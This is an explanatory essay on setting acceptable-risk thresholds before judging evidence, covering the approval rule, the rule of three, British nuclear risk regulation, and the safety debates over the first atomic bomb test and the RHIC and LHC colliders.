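# Fixing an acceptable level of risk in advance, and burdens of proof that can never be met

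## What it means to fix an acceptable risk in advance

Many steps people take to protect themselves carry their own dangers. A vaccine prevents a disease but injures a few of the people who receive it. A ban on a hazardous chemical can push manufacturers towards a substitute that nobody has studied as closely. A safety measure is an action like these, which reduces a danger but may itself cause harm. Before it is used, someone has to decide whether its own risk is low enough, and a regulator, a competitor or a worried member of the public usually asks for proof that it is safe.

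Nobody can literally supply that proof. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explained in a guide for the general public, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), that there is no such thing as "nil risk", and that even a person who stays at home runs the risk of a house fire. Anyone who asks for proof must therefore have some level of risk above zero in mind. An acceptable-risk threshold makes that level explicit. The decision-maker states it before judging the evidence, and goes ahead if the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once the measure and its safeguards are in place, is at or below it.

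Fixing the number in advance matters because both sides have reasons to change it once they see the evidence. An opponent who sees good evidence that a measure kills fewer than one user in 10,000 can reply that the real requirement was one in 100,000. A manufacturer with disappointing results can decide that one in 1,000 was fine all along. Ordinary risk management guards against this through the order of its steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which planners choose the criteria for acceptable risk at the outset, before anyone analyses the risks and compares them with the criteria.

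A threshold can still change over time if the decision-maker announces the change beforehand. NASA sets a maximum tolerable risk to the crew for a new spacecraft's first flights and a stricter long-term goal, on the grounds that early designs carry more risk than it would accept for repeated missions. Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014) explain the policy in *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* and add that NASA's rules do not specify how fast a programme must get from the threshold to the goal. This is a gap, because a programme could stay near the threshold for years and still claim to be improving.

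### Threshold, standard of proof and baseline

"Prove it is safe" runs three matters together. The threshold concerns how much risk would be too much. The standard of proof concerns how confident the decision-maker must be that the residual risk really lies at or below the threshold. The baseline risk is the harm to expect if nobody uses the measure at all. (The burden of proof is a separate rule again: it settles which side loses when the evidence is insufficient.)

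People often confuse disagreements about how much risk to accept with disagreements about how much evidence to require. Two officials may argue for months over whether a drug is "proven safe" when both would accept one death in 10,000 and differ only over whether to require 95% or 99% confidence that the risk is no higher. More data will probably settle that argument, but no trial can settle whether one death in 10,000 is too many, because the answer depends on what people are willing to accept in return for the benefit.

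The baseline is the easiest part to overlook, because a demand for proof directs everyone's attention to the measure. HSE reminded its readers that in avoiding one kind of risk they are usually choosing another. Its successor in the nuclear field, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), faces this problem at old waste stores. Emptying a decaying store can raise the risk for a while, and nobody can make the store safe by switching it off. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) therefore has inspectors weigh the temporary increase against the continuing risks of doing nothing. An inspector who considered only the risk of the clean-up could forbid it and leave the waste in the decaying store.

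### The approval rule

How confident should a decision-maker be? The answer follows from the two mistakes that are possible. Let p be the probability, given the evidence so far, that the measure is unsafe, in the sense that its residual risk exceeds the threshold. Going ahead with an unsafe measure is a wrongful approval, with some cost A. Blocking a safe one is a wrongful refusal, with some cost R. The expected cost of approving is p × A, and the expected cost of refusing is (1 − p) × R. Approval is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

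p × A ≤ (1 − p) × R.

The loss ratio L is A divided by R, or how many times worse a wrongful approval is than a wrongful refusal. Dividing both sides by R and rearranging gives

p ≤ 1 / (1 + L).

If approving something unsafe is 100 times as bad as rejecting something safe, a loss ratio of 100, the decision-maker should approve only if the probability of "unsafe" is at most 1/101, a little under 1%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the loss ratio is 1 and the probability can be as high as 1/2. Requiring 95% confidence in safety amounts to a loss ratio of 19, which few people who use the 95% convention have chosen deliberately.

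As long as the ratio of the loss from a wrongful approval to the loss from a wrongful refusal is finite, the permitted probability of harm stays above zero. Someone who insists on certainty is in effect treating a wrongful approval as infinitely bad, or a wrongful refusal as harmless. Disputes over the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious possible harm justifies caution before the evidence is complete, are largely about how high this ratio should be.

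The baseline affects the rule through the loss ratio, R, so choosing R for a measure requires first considering what would happen without it. A ratio of 100 may be sensible for a new hay fever tablet, because a patient who goes without it loses little. If the same tablet prevented plague, refusing it would do enormous harm, and the ratio would have to be lower.

The rule simplifies in two ways. It treats every unsafe measure as equally bad, although one that slightly exceeds the threshold does much less damage than one that exceeds it a hundredfold. It also offers only two choices, when in practice a decision-maker can often wait and collect more data. The baseline harm continues to accumulate during the wait.

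### What a clean record can show

To apply the rule, the decision-maker needs a probability, and for rare harms the evidence is often a run of uses in which nothing went wrong. Such a run sets a ceiling on the failure rate. Suppose each use fails with the same small probability r, independently of the others. The chance of getting through n uses with no failure is then (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

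(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = −2.996. For small r, ln(1 − r) is very nearly −r, so r is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a surgeon has done 100 operations with no deaths, the death rate could still be as high as 3%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), the surgeons Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged their profession to remember the rule whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero, and said it applies when there are more than 30 patients. They took it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, which they say asked whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong.

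The result is an upper limit on the risk, but people readily mistake it for an estimate. Open University teaching material on risk similarly warns that when a risk is given as "one in a million", the true risk is probably much lower and may be zero. The limit also holds only if past uses resemble future ones and someone would have noticed a failure. A doctor who follows thirty thousand people for a month learns almost nothing about the risk of a cancer that takes ten years to appear. A single failure in n uses raises the 95% limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

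Strictly, a 95% confidence bound describes how often the method goes wrong over many applications, whereas the approval rule calls for a probability about one particular measure. The two nearly coincide for a decision-maker who starts with no opinion and treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean uses, the probability that the true rate exceeds a threshold t is then about e^(−nt). Setting that equal to 1/(1 + L) gives the number of clean uses needed:

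n ≈ ln(1 + L) / t.

With L at 19 this is the rule of three again, since ln(20) is 2.996.

### An invented example

Suppose a hypothetical disease kills 200 people in every 100,000 each year, and a measure taken once a year prevents 80% of those deaths. The measure saves 160 people per 100,000, so its break-even risk, the level at which the harm it causes equals the harm it prevents, is 160 deaths per 100,000.

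Researchers give the measure to 30,000 people for a year and find that it causes no deaths. They would need a comparison group to be sure of this, because the disease itself would still kill about 12 of the 30,000. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the measure's own risk is 3/30,000, or 10 per 100,000, which is one-sixteenth of the break-even risk. Even if the true risk were that high, the measure would save a net 150 lives per 100,000 people each year.

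Now suppose an objector wants evidence that the measure kills fewer than one user in a million. The researchers would need about 3 million uses without a death, a hundred times as many as in the trial they have just run. In a country of 10 million people, 16,000 people would die for each year spent gathering that evidence instead of using the measure. Going by the existing trial, the measure itself could plausibly kill at most about 1,000 people in that year.

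A cautious health ministry might set the threshold at one tenth of the break-even rate, or 16 deaths per 100,000. The table shows how many clean uses different loss ratios would require at that threshold, alongside the number for a threshold of one in a million.

| Loss ratio | Highest permitted probability of "unsafe" | Clean uses needed for 16 per 100,000 | Clean uses needed for 1 per million |
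|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4,300 | 690,000 |
| 19 | 5% | 18,700 | 3.0 million |
| 100 | 1% | 28,800 | 4.6 million |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 43,200 | 6.9 million |

The 30,000-person trial is just large enough for a ministry with a loss ratio of 100. The table also shows that requiring high confidence enlarges the trial much less than setting a very low threshold does. Raising the loss ratio from 19 to 1,000 a little more than doubles the size of the trial, because the size depends on the ratio only through its logarithm. Lowering the threshold from 16 per 100,000 to one per million multiplies the size by 160.

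The ministry could count the same caution several times. It has already set its threshold at a tenth of break-even. If it then adds a loss ratio of 100, and its analysts also choose the most pessimistic value for every uncertain input, the final requirement may be far stricter than anyone intended. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a paper from the University of Strathclyde, makes a similar criticism of the rule of three. When analysts combine several such bounds, the pessimism compounds beyond the stated 5%, and comparisons between interventions can become incoherent if one risk comes from the rule and another from a different method. ONR has seen pessimism backfire in the analysis of severe reactor accidents, where it can lead an operator to conclude wrongly that no further precaution is worth taking. It recommends realistic estimates in such cases, with checks for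 small changes in assumptions that would make the consequences much worse.

### Two kinds of unmeetable burden

A burden of proof is unmeetable if no obtainable evidence could satisfy it. This happens in two ways, and they call for different remedies.

Some demands, such as "show that it is safe" or "show that you have considered every possible danger", set no acceptable level of risk. No trial can satisfy them, whether it has 30,000 people or 30 million, because there is no figure to compare the result with. HSE refused to impose a demand of this kind on nuclear plants. It required a modern plant to withstand any earthquake with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 or more. Beyond that, it thought it unreasonable to require proof that a plant could cope with every natural event anyone might imagine, and instead required margins of strength in the major components. The remedy for a demand without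 a level is to ask for one. An objector who cannot name any result that would change the decision is opposing the measure outright rather than asking for evidence, though that position may be defensible.

Other objectors do name an acceptable level of risk, such as one in a million, but no feasible test can show that it has been met. Researchers can at least estimate how much testing it would take. HSE ran into the limits of testing with the computer programs that shut reactors down. Engineers cannot try the astronomical number of possible combinations of input signals, and a test on a representative sample can demonstrate only fairly modest reliability. HSE concluded in 1992 that no one could justifiably claim that such software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. For the same reason, testers can establish only so much about rare failures in AI models.

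HSE allowed the software but insisted on a simpler, hardwired shutdown system as a backup, so that safety no longer depended on a reliability figure nobody could demonstrate. If a computer that fails once in 10,000 demands has a backup that fails once in 1,000, and the two fail independently, both will fail together once in 10 million demands. Showing that by testing the whole arrangement would take 30 million demands, whereas showing the two separate figures takes about 33,000. The weak point is the assumption of independence, since one fault or one confused operator can disable both systems, and HSE's analysts had to allow for that.

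Nuclear safety depends on this kind of reasoning. HSE put the chance of a large release of radioactivity from a modern plant at well below 1 in 100,000 a year. Establishing even 1 in 100,000 from operating records would take 300,000 reactor-years without such a release, or more than 8,000 years of running the 35 or so reactors Britain then had. Engineers instead work out the ways a plant could fail and add up the probabilities, using the known failure rates of its parts. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

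Such calculations are well known to leave out dangers nobody thought of. Dezfuli and colleagues point to the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*, both of which involved component interactions that engineers had underestimated. They propose reserving part of the threshold for unknown dangers, using the record of similar systems to decide how much, and requiring the calculated risk to fit within the remainder. For illustration, if the threshold were 1 in 100 and past experience suggested that unforeseen causes contribute half the risk of a new design, the calculated risk would have to stay below 1 in 200. This method lets a decision-maker take ignorance seriously without setting a demand that can never be met.

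### Where the number comes from

Regulators commonly choose a threshold by comparing it with risks people already accept, weighing costs against benefits, or writing a fixed numerical limit into the rules. British nuclear regulators use all three methods.

HSE set its limits by comparing them with risks people already ran. It found that the highest risk of death that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted was around 1 in 1,000 a year, with only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots running more. It argued that any large industrial plant should expose members of the public to at most a tenth of that, so it treated a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable. That was roughly the average risk of dying in a traffic accident at the time. HSE called a risk below 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable", because a risk of that size, about the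 same as that of being electrocuted at home, does not lead people to change their ordinary behaviour.

Comparing risks has the advantage of starting from how people live, but it assumes that a risk people put up with in one setting is a fair guide to what they would put up with in another. HSE admitted that the same chance of death from two hazards does not mean the same thing to everyone, particularly when people have chosen one hazard and not the other.

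HSE called risks between the two limits "tolerable" rather than "acceptable", meaning that people live with them for the sake of a benefit and expect someone to keep reducing them. For these risks the operator weighs costs, and the law requires it to keep making improvements until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The courts have never said how large a disproportion counts as gross. For high risks ONR starts from a factor of 10, which came from evidence to a public inquiry in the 1980s, so an operator might have to spend up to £10 million to avert harm worth £1 million. This test suits a plant that society has already decided to have, but it helps less with the earlier decision about whether to have the plant, which is where the break-even calculation belongs.

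Fixed limits are the easiest to enforce. A few of Britain's nuclear limits, which cover radiation doses, are law, and an operator who exceeds one must get back below it. The rest, including the 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million figures, are guidance for ONR's inspectors. ONR will let a plant run above an upper guidance limit if the operator can show that it has no practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term and has a plan to reduce it later. This flexibility is sensible for the old waste stores, but it means that "unacceptable" is not a strict limit.

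None of these methods makes the number objective. The risk consultancy DNV says in *Risk criteria* (2017) that technical advice can guide the choice but not determine it, and that the figures express an organisation's own judgement. HSE thought Parliament and the people who bear the risk should have the final word. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, an independent review for the British government, recommended that ministers define what is tolerable, rather than individual regulators, to correct what it saw as an overly conservative culture.

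The government largely agreed with the diagnosis. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it kept HSE's framework but said the nuclear industry had come to interpret it too cautiously. Its main example was a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the radiation dose a member of the public may receive from a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The government believed this target led regulators to impose expensive upgrades with no health benefit.

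The way the lower limit works helps explain the drift. Inspectors stop pressing for improvements once a risk is broadly acceptable, but the operator's legal duty to keep reducing it continues, and an anxious operator can treat the limit as another target to beat. ONR (2026) proposed a remedy in a July consultation on its safety principles. Under the draft, the lower values would be renamed "Regulatory Focus Levels", inspectors would not seek further improvements once a plant meets them, and the off-site dose figure for normal operation would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. ONR planned to publish the final version by the end of 2026, and in July was still waiting for a government panel's findings on what "tolerable" should mean.

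## The first atomic bomb test and particle colliders

Nuclear engineers can work from the failure records of a plant's parts, but a catastrophe that could happen only once leaves no record. The first atomic bomb and the big particle colliders, though not safety measures, are the clearest examples of people asking for a risk limit that can be tested only by doing the thing itself. By the rule of three, showing that a risk is below three in a million takes a million trials without a failure. If the failure would end life on Earth, even the first trial takes the risk that the limit was supposed to govern.

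### The bomb and the atmosphere

In 1942 a small group of physicists at Berkeley was working on the theory of an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the nearby air enough for more nuclei to fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, later the head of theory at Los Alamos, checked the idea and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Bethe told the story in 1991 to the journalist John Horgan, who published it in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. By the first test, on 16 July 1945, Enrico Fermi was jokingly taking bets on whether the atmosphere would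 burn.

The public heard little of this until 1959, when a Sunday newspaper supplement published the novelist Pearl Buck's account of a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if calculations had shown that the chances of vaporising the Earth were "more than approximately three in one million". The calculated chance was "slightly less", and the work continued. Horgan gives Buck's figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller and appears to be a mistake.

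If Compton did set the limit at three in a million, the loss ratio under the approval rule is about 333,000, meaning that he judged ending the world to be that many times worse than going without the bomb. Buck quoted him as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

The physicists' own calculation contains no such figure. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote it up in Los Alamos report LA-602, dated August 1946, a year after the test. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen nuclei add to the hot air with the energy that electrons radiate away. Air is transparent to that radiation, so most of it escapes instead of heating more nitrogen. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Where they did not know a quantity, they deliberately chose a value that made the reaction more likely to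 spread. In the harsher version of the calculation, for example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse every time they collide.

Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, to low single figures at the top of the range, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could heat the air that much. In a large enough volume of hot air, the electrons would also lose energy to light through Compton scattering, which would quench the reaction.

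LA-602 therefore gives a ratio of losses to gains but no probability. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), found nothing in it from which to derive the figure of three in a million. LA-602 does mention a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and it calls for further work because the argument is complex and its experimental basis thin.

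Historians and physicists dispute whether Compton's threshold ever existed. Bethe wrote in 1976 that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, who in his view had never seen the calculations. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the science writer Philip Ball notes that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. Kent is more inclined to trust the article because, as far as he knows, Compton never corrected it, even though it made him look as if he had gambled with the future of humanity. When Kent asked Bethe about the threshold through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large".

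Compton probably did say something of the kind to Buck, but nobody has produced evidence that the limit governed the project. The phrase "slightly less" is also suspicious, because a limit chosen in advance would fall just above the calculated risk only by luck. People have kept citing the figure anyway, including in a recent proposal that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant" for their own systems.

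Bethe's public statements also grew firmer over the years. In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken". *Time* reported that he told a Senate committee soon after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". By 1991 he was calling the idea "absolute nonsense". When everyone's life is at stake, the difference between "extremely unlikely" and "impossible" can decide whether to go ahead, though it matters little for most purposes. Half a century later, physicists had to argue about that difference in public.

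### The killer strangelet

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. After newspapers asked whether the machine might destroy the Earth, Brookhaven's director commissioned a review from four physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek. They examined the danger of a "killer strangelet" most closely.

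Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet is a hypothetical particle that also contains many strange quarks, and some theorists have suggested that such matter could be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would repel other nuclei and do no harm. A negatively charged one would attract and absorb nuclei one after another, possibly until it had turned the planet into a ball about 200 metres wide.

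In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised version of their report, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues gave theoretical reasons to dismiss the idea. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to do damage and be negatively charged, and the collider would have to make one. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely. Making a cold, delicate strangelet in such a hot collision would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace. Using a model they considered generous, they put the chance that RHIC would ever make a typical dangerous strangelet at about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

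They also wanted evidence that relied less on theory, and found it on the Moon. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei, and they have been hitting the lunar surface for about 5 billion years. In that time iron nuclei have struck iron nuclei there about 10²⁸ times, at energies that earlier accelerators had already reached. Most strangelets made this way would break up before coming to rest, so the reviewers cut the number by a factor of a million, to 10²². If each collision has a probability p of starting a runaway reaction, the Moon should have suffered about 10²² × p of them. It has suffered none, so p is presumably below about 1 in 10²². RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years, which gives an upper limit on its lifetime risk of

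2 × 10¹¹ / 10²² = 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

This figure depends heavily on which lunar collisions count as similar to those in the collider. If only iron collisions at RHIC's higher energy count, the limit rises to 1 in 100,000. If only gold striking iron at that energy counts, the effective number of lunar collisions drops to about 2 × 10¹¹, the same as RHIC's own total. The limit is then 1, so the Moon's survival does not constrain the risk.

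When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, any strangelet produced would fly off at great speed and probably shatter. In RHIC, two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, tried to account for this difference by considering the rare cases in which two cosmic rays collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from such collisions would drift until a forming star swept them up, and would later destroy the star in something like a supernova. A typical galaxy has at most about five supernovae every thousand years. If strangelets cause no more than half of them, the risk from RHIC is below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years.

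Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent pointed out that this was a mistake. If the risk were at their upper limit of two in a billion a year, the expected number of catastrophes over 500 million years would be one. The limit is therefore compatible with a high probability that the collider would destroy the Earth during the run.

### A "comfortable margin of error"

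The first version of the Brookhaven review contained a similar error. On one set of cautious assumptions, its figures implied only that the risk was below about 1 in 10,000 over the life of the collider, and the reviewers described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". (The published version of Kent's paper gives the figure as 1 in 5,000, because he had accidentally doubled the probability. He corrected it in 2015.)

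Kent has offered a guess about how four able physicists came to write this. They had reasoned that if RHIC were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays would have made 10,000 or more dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would then be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. But this excludes only a near-certain catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of lunar strangelets would be one, and the Moon would have a 37% (e⁻¹) chance of surviving. At the usual 95% confidence, the Moon's survival excludes only risks above about 3 in 10,000.

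After Kent criticised the wording, the reviewers withdrew it. Their revised calculation lowered the weakest useful limit tenfold, to 1 in 100,000. They also said they would not try to decide what upper limit was acceptable, and based the case for safety on theory. Kent thought the revision was adequate as science but troubling as public policy. As he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiment partly on the basis of the original, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version.

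The astronomical limits also depend on theory more than they appear to. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, played devil's advocate and looked for ways round them. A strangelet that lasted a second would have ample time to start consuming the Earth, but one made in space would decay long before any star formed around it, so the supernova record would be no evidence about the risk. He argued that people relying on a limit of 2 in 100 million need at least that much confidence in every assumption behind it. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that contrived assumptions could invalidate any limit of this kind, but replied that such assumptions do not make a disaster more likely.

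### A limit borrowed from radiation policy

Neither group had worked out how small the risk needed to be, so Kent tried to. He first converted the limits into expected deaths, reasoning that a limit is reassuring only if people would still go ahead knowing that the risk was exactly that high. With 6 billion people alive, a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to 120 deaths, and 1 in 100,000 to 60,000. No government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. Multiplying the limit by the world's population is ordinary risk analysis, though De Rújula called it "absurd". Kent argued that it probably understates the harm, because most people regard a small chance of losing everyone as at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number.

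He then looked for an existing policy to compare with. Britain's radiation protection board required that the chance of a rare natural event causing serious radiation injuries at a nuclear waste site stay below 1 in a million a year. Such an event might typically kill about five people. Applying the same limit on expected deaths to the whole human population gives

(10⁻⁶ × 5) / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

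Kent's limit allows about one expected death every 200,000 years, but it leaves out future generations. If they were counted, and humanity could otherwise survive for another billion years at about its present size, the loss would be some 10¹⁷ lives instead of 6 billion, and the limit would fall to about 10⁻²² a year.

A different reading of British safety policy gives a limit a billion times higher than Kent's. HSE regards a risk to an individual of 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable, and a machine with a 1 in a million yearly chance of destroying the Earth would expose each person to that risk. Kent's method is more sensible here, since a limit on individual risk takes no account of how many people would die together. The scaling is less convincing, though. Waste engineers may be able to meet a strict limit at moderate cost, but that does not show that the public would give up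 a collider to avoid a few millionths of an expected death a year.

Kent himself considered a similar objection, that he had counted the experiment's possible harms but left out its benefits. He agreed that 10⁻¹⁵ might be too strict once the benefits were weighed, particularly if basic physics has even a tiny chance of leading to a discovery that saves many lives. He added that defenders of the collider would then have to argue that its benefits justified the risk, whereas they had told the public that the risk was negligible.

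Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a looser standard, the "asteroid test". Under this test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of an asteroid big enough to threaten human survival hitting the Earth, which is very roughly 1 in a billion a year. Kent was unpersuaded, because an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could hardly excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. People may also be able to deflect asteroids.

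Some figures in the table are limits on how much risk people would accept, and others are upper limits on how large the risk could be.

| Figure | Kind | Chance of destroying the Earth | Expected deaths among 6 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton's reported threshold | Acceptable risk | 3 in 1 million, for one test | 18,000 |
| Brookhaven's first review, cautious case | Upper limit on the risk | 1 in 10,000 over ten years | 600,000 |
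| Brookhaven's revised review, cautious case | Upper limit on the risk | 1 in 100,000 over ten years | 60,000 |
| Dar and colleagues | Upper limit on the risk | 2 in 100 million over ten years | 120 |
| Asteroid test | Acceptable risk | 1 in a billion a year | 6 a year |
| Kent | Acceptable risk | 10⁻¹⁵ a year | 0.000006 a year |

Kent did not expect everyone to agree on a single number. He mainly proposed that experts and the public debate acceptable limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and that researchers find out well ahead of time whether the experiment can meet them. He wanted people with no stake in the experiment to take part. At Brookhaven, the facility's managers had picked the physicists, who had applied their own idea of a comfortable risk after seeing the results. Kent warned that reassurance given this way can look like public relations even when it is sincere.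 Fixing the limit early also leaves time to act on it. He thought more theoretical work, perhaps with a cautious preliminary run, could almost certainly have lowered the upper bounds on RHIC's risk very significantly.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a team of physicists does calculate that the risk is below 10⁻¹⁵. Their calculation might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to take this into account. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound, but a decision-maker needs P(X), the probability of catastrophe overall:

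P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader still thinks catastrophe unlikely, and puts that at 1 in 1,000 too. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The chance of catastrophe is now just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the physicists refined their estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³⁰, the total would still be about one in a million. Calling a catastrophe "impossible", as Bethe did, sets P(X|A) to zero but doesn't change the second term.

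Ord and colleagues collected evidence that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate, even for the work of careful scientists. One statistical model suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. In 1954 Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Dar and colleagues' argument has around 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in it.

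In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in its safety assessments. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 10⁻¹² a year. This bound is much stronger than the one from supernovae, but still a thousand times higher than Kent's limit.

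RHIC's own record adds very little evidence that it is safe. It began colliding gold nuclei in 2000, and by the rule of three, 25 years without a catastrophe show only that the risk is below about 12% a year. Even that limit is not strictly justified, because no one would have survived a catastrophe to record it.

It is hard to see how any single argument could satisfy Kent. If an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 10⁻¹² to bring the total risk under 10⁻¹⁵. Ord and colleagues anticipated the objection that their method makes the situation hopeless because any argument might be wrong. They replied that a second, independent argument reduces the remaining doubt, since both would have to fail, and that a small remaining doubt can be acceptable if the risk it adds is small enough given the stakes. If four independent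 arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all four failing would be 10⁻¹². If the chance of catastrophe were then 1 in 1,000, the total risk would be 10⁻¹⁵.

The arguments may not be independent, which was also the difficulty with HSE's backup shutdown system. Kent had already noted that the theoretical and astronomical arguments about strangelets share assumptions, so one misunderstanding of how strangelets behave could undermine both. If the chance of a shared mistake is one in a million, adding more arguments that share it cannot reduce the chance that they all fail below one in a million.

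P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety case fails, then matters most, and physicists have no good way to measure it. It can be very small. A hole in a proof that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world would give nobody reason to worry, because nobody knows of any way a pencil could do it. Jaffe and colleagues made a similar point when they said that defeating their astronomical limits would not make strangelets more likely. But physicists can describe step by step how a strangelet disaster could happen, which makes it harder to dismiss than the pencil. Kent's limit comes close to an unmeetable burden of proof for a new collider, because there is no obvious way to show that the machine meets it. Kent accepted that a policy nobody could apply consistently would need to change, though he wanted to see specific examples before giving it up.

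### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN faced the same questions with its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which collides protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. This time the main worry was that it might create microscopic black holes. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, CERN's 2003 safety review relied on the theory that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. Stephen Hawking had predicted this evaporation, but no one had observed it. After two physicists suggested in 2001 that a collider could test Hawking's theory, critics asked how CERN could rely on that theory for safety.

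*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) relies mainly on a comparison between the collider and cosmic-ray collisions of equal or greater energy. It uses special relativity to relate a fast particle hitting a stationary one to two beams meeting head-on. The reviewers state that they assume special relativity holds, and note that laboratory experiments have tested it accurately at the relevant speeds.

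A separate 2008 paper by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano examined black holes in detail, and Ord and colleagues cited it as a good example of using several arguments to support one another. Giddings and Mangano first argued that several physical theories imply rapid evaporation. If that is wrong, a stable black hole would be dangerous only if it could also shed its electric charge, because the Earth would already have captured charged ones made by cosmic rays, and it has survived. Known physics suggests that a black hole unable to evaporate could not shed its charge either. If that is wrong too, some of these black holes would grow too slowly to destroy the Earth before its natural end. Cosmic rays would have made the faster-growing kinds in white dwarfs and neutron stars, and these black holes would have destroyed the stars long before they reached the ages astronomers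 observe.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", but gave no probability. Ord and colleagues thought the combined safety case much stronger than any of its parts, but not strong enough to settle the matter alone. To illustrate, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, a far looser limit than Kent's. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of catastrophe would have to stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the whole safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument. They recommended that an interdisciplinary group estimate both probabilities and decide how many expected deaths would be acceptable.

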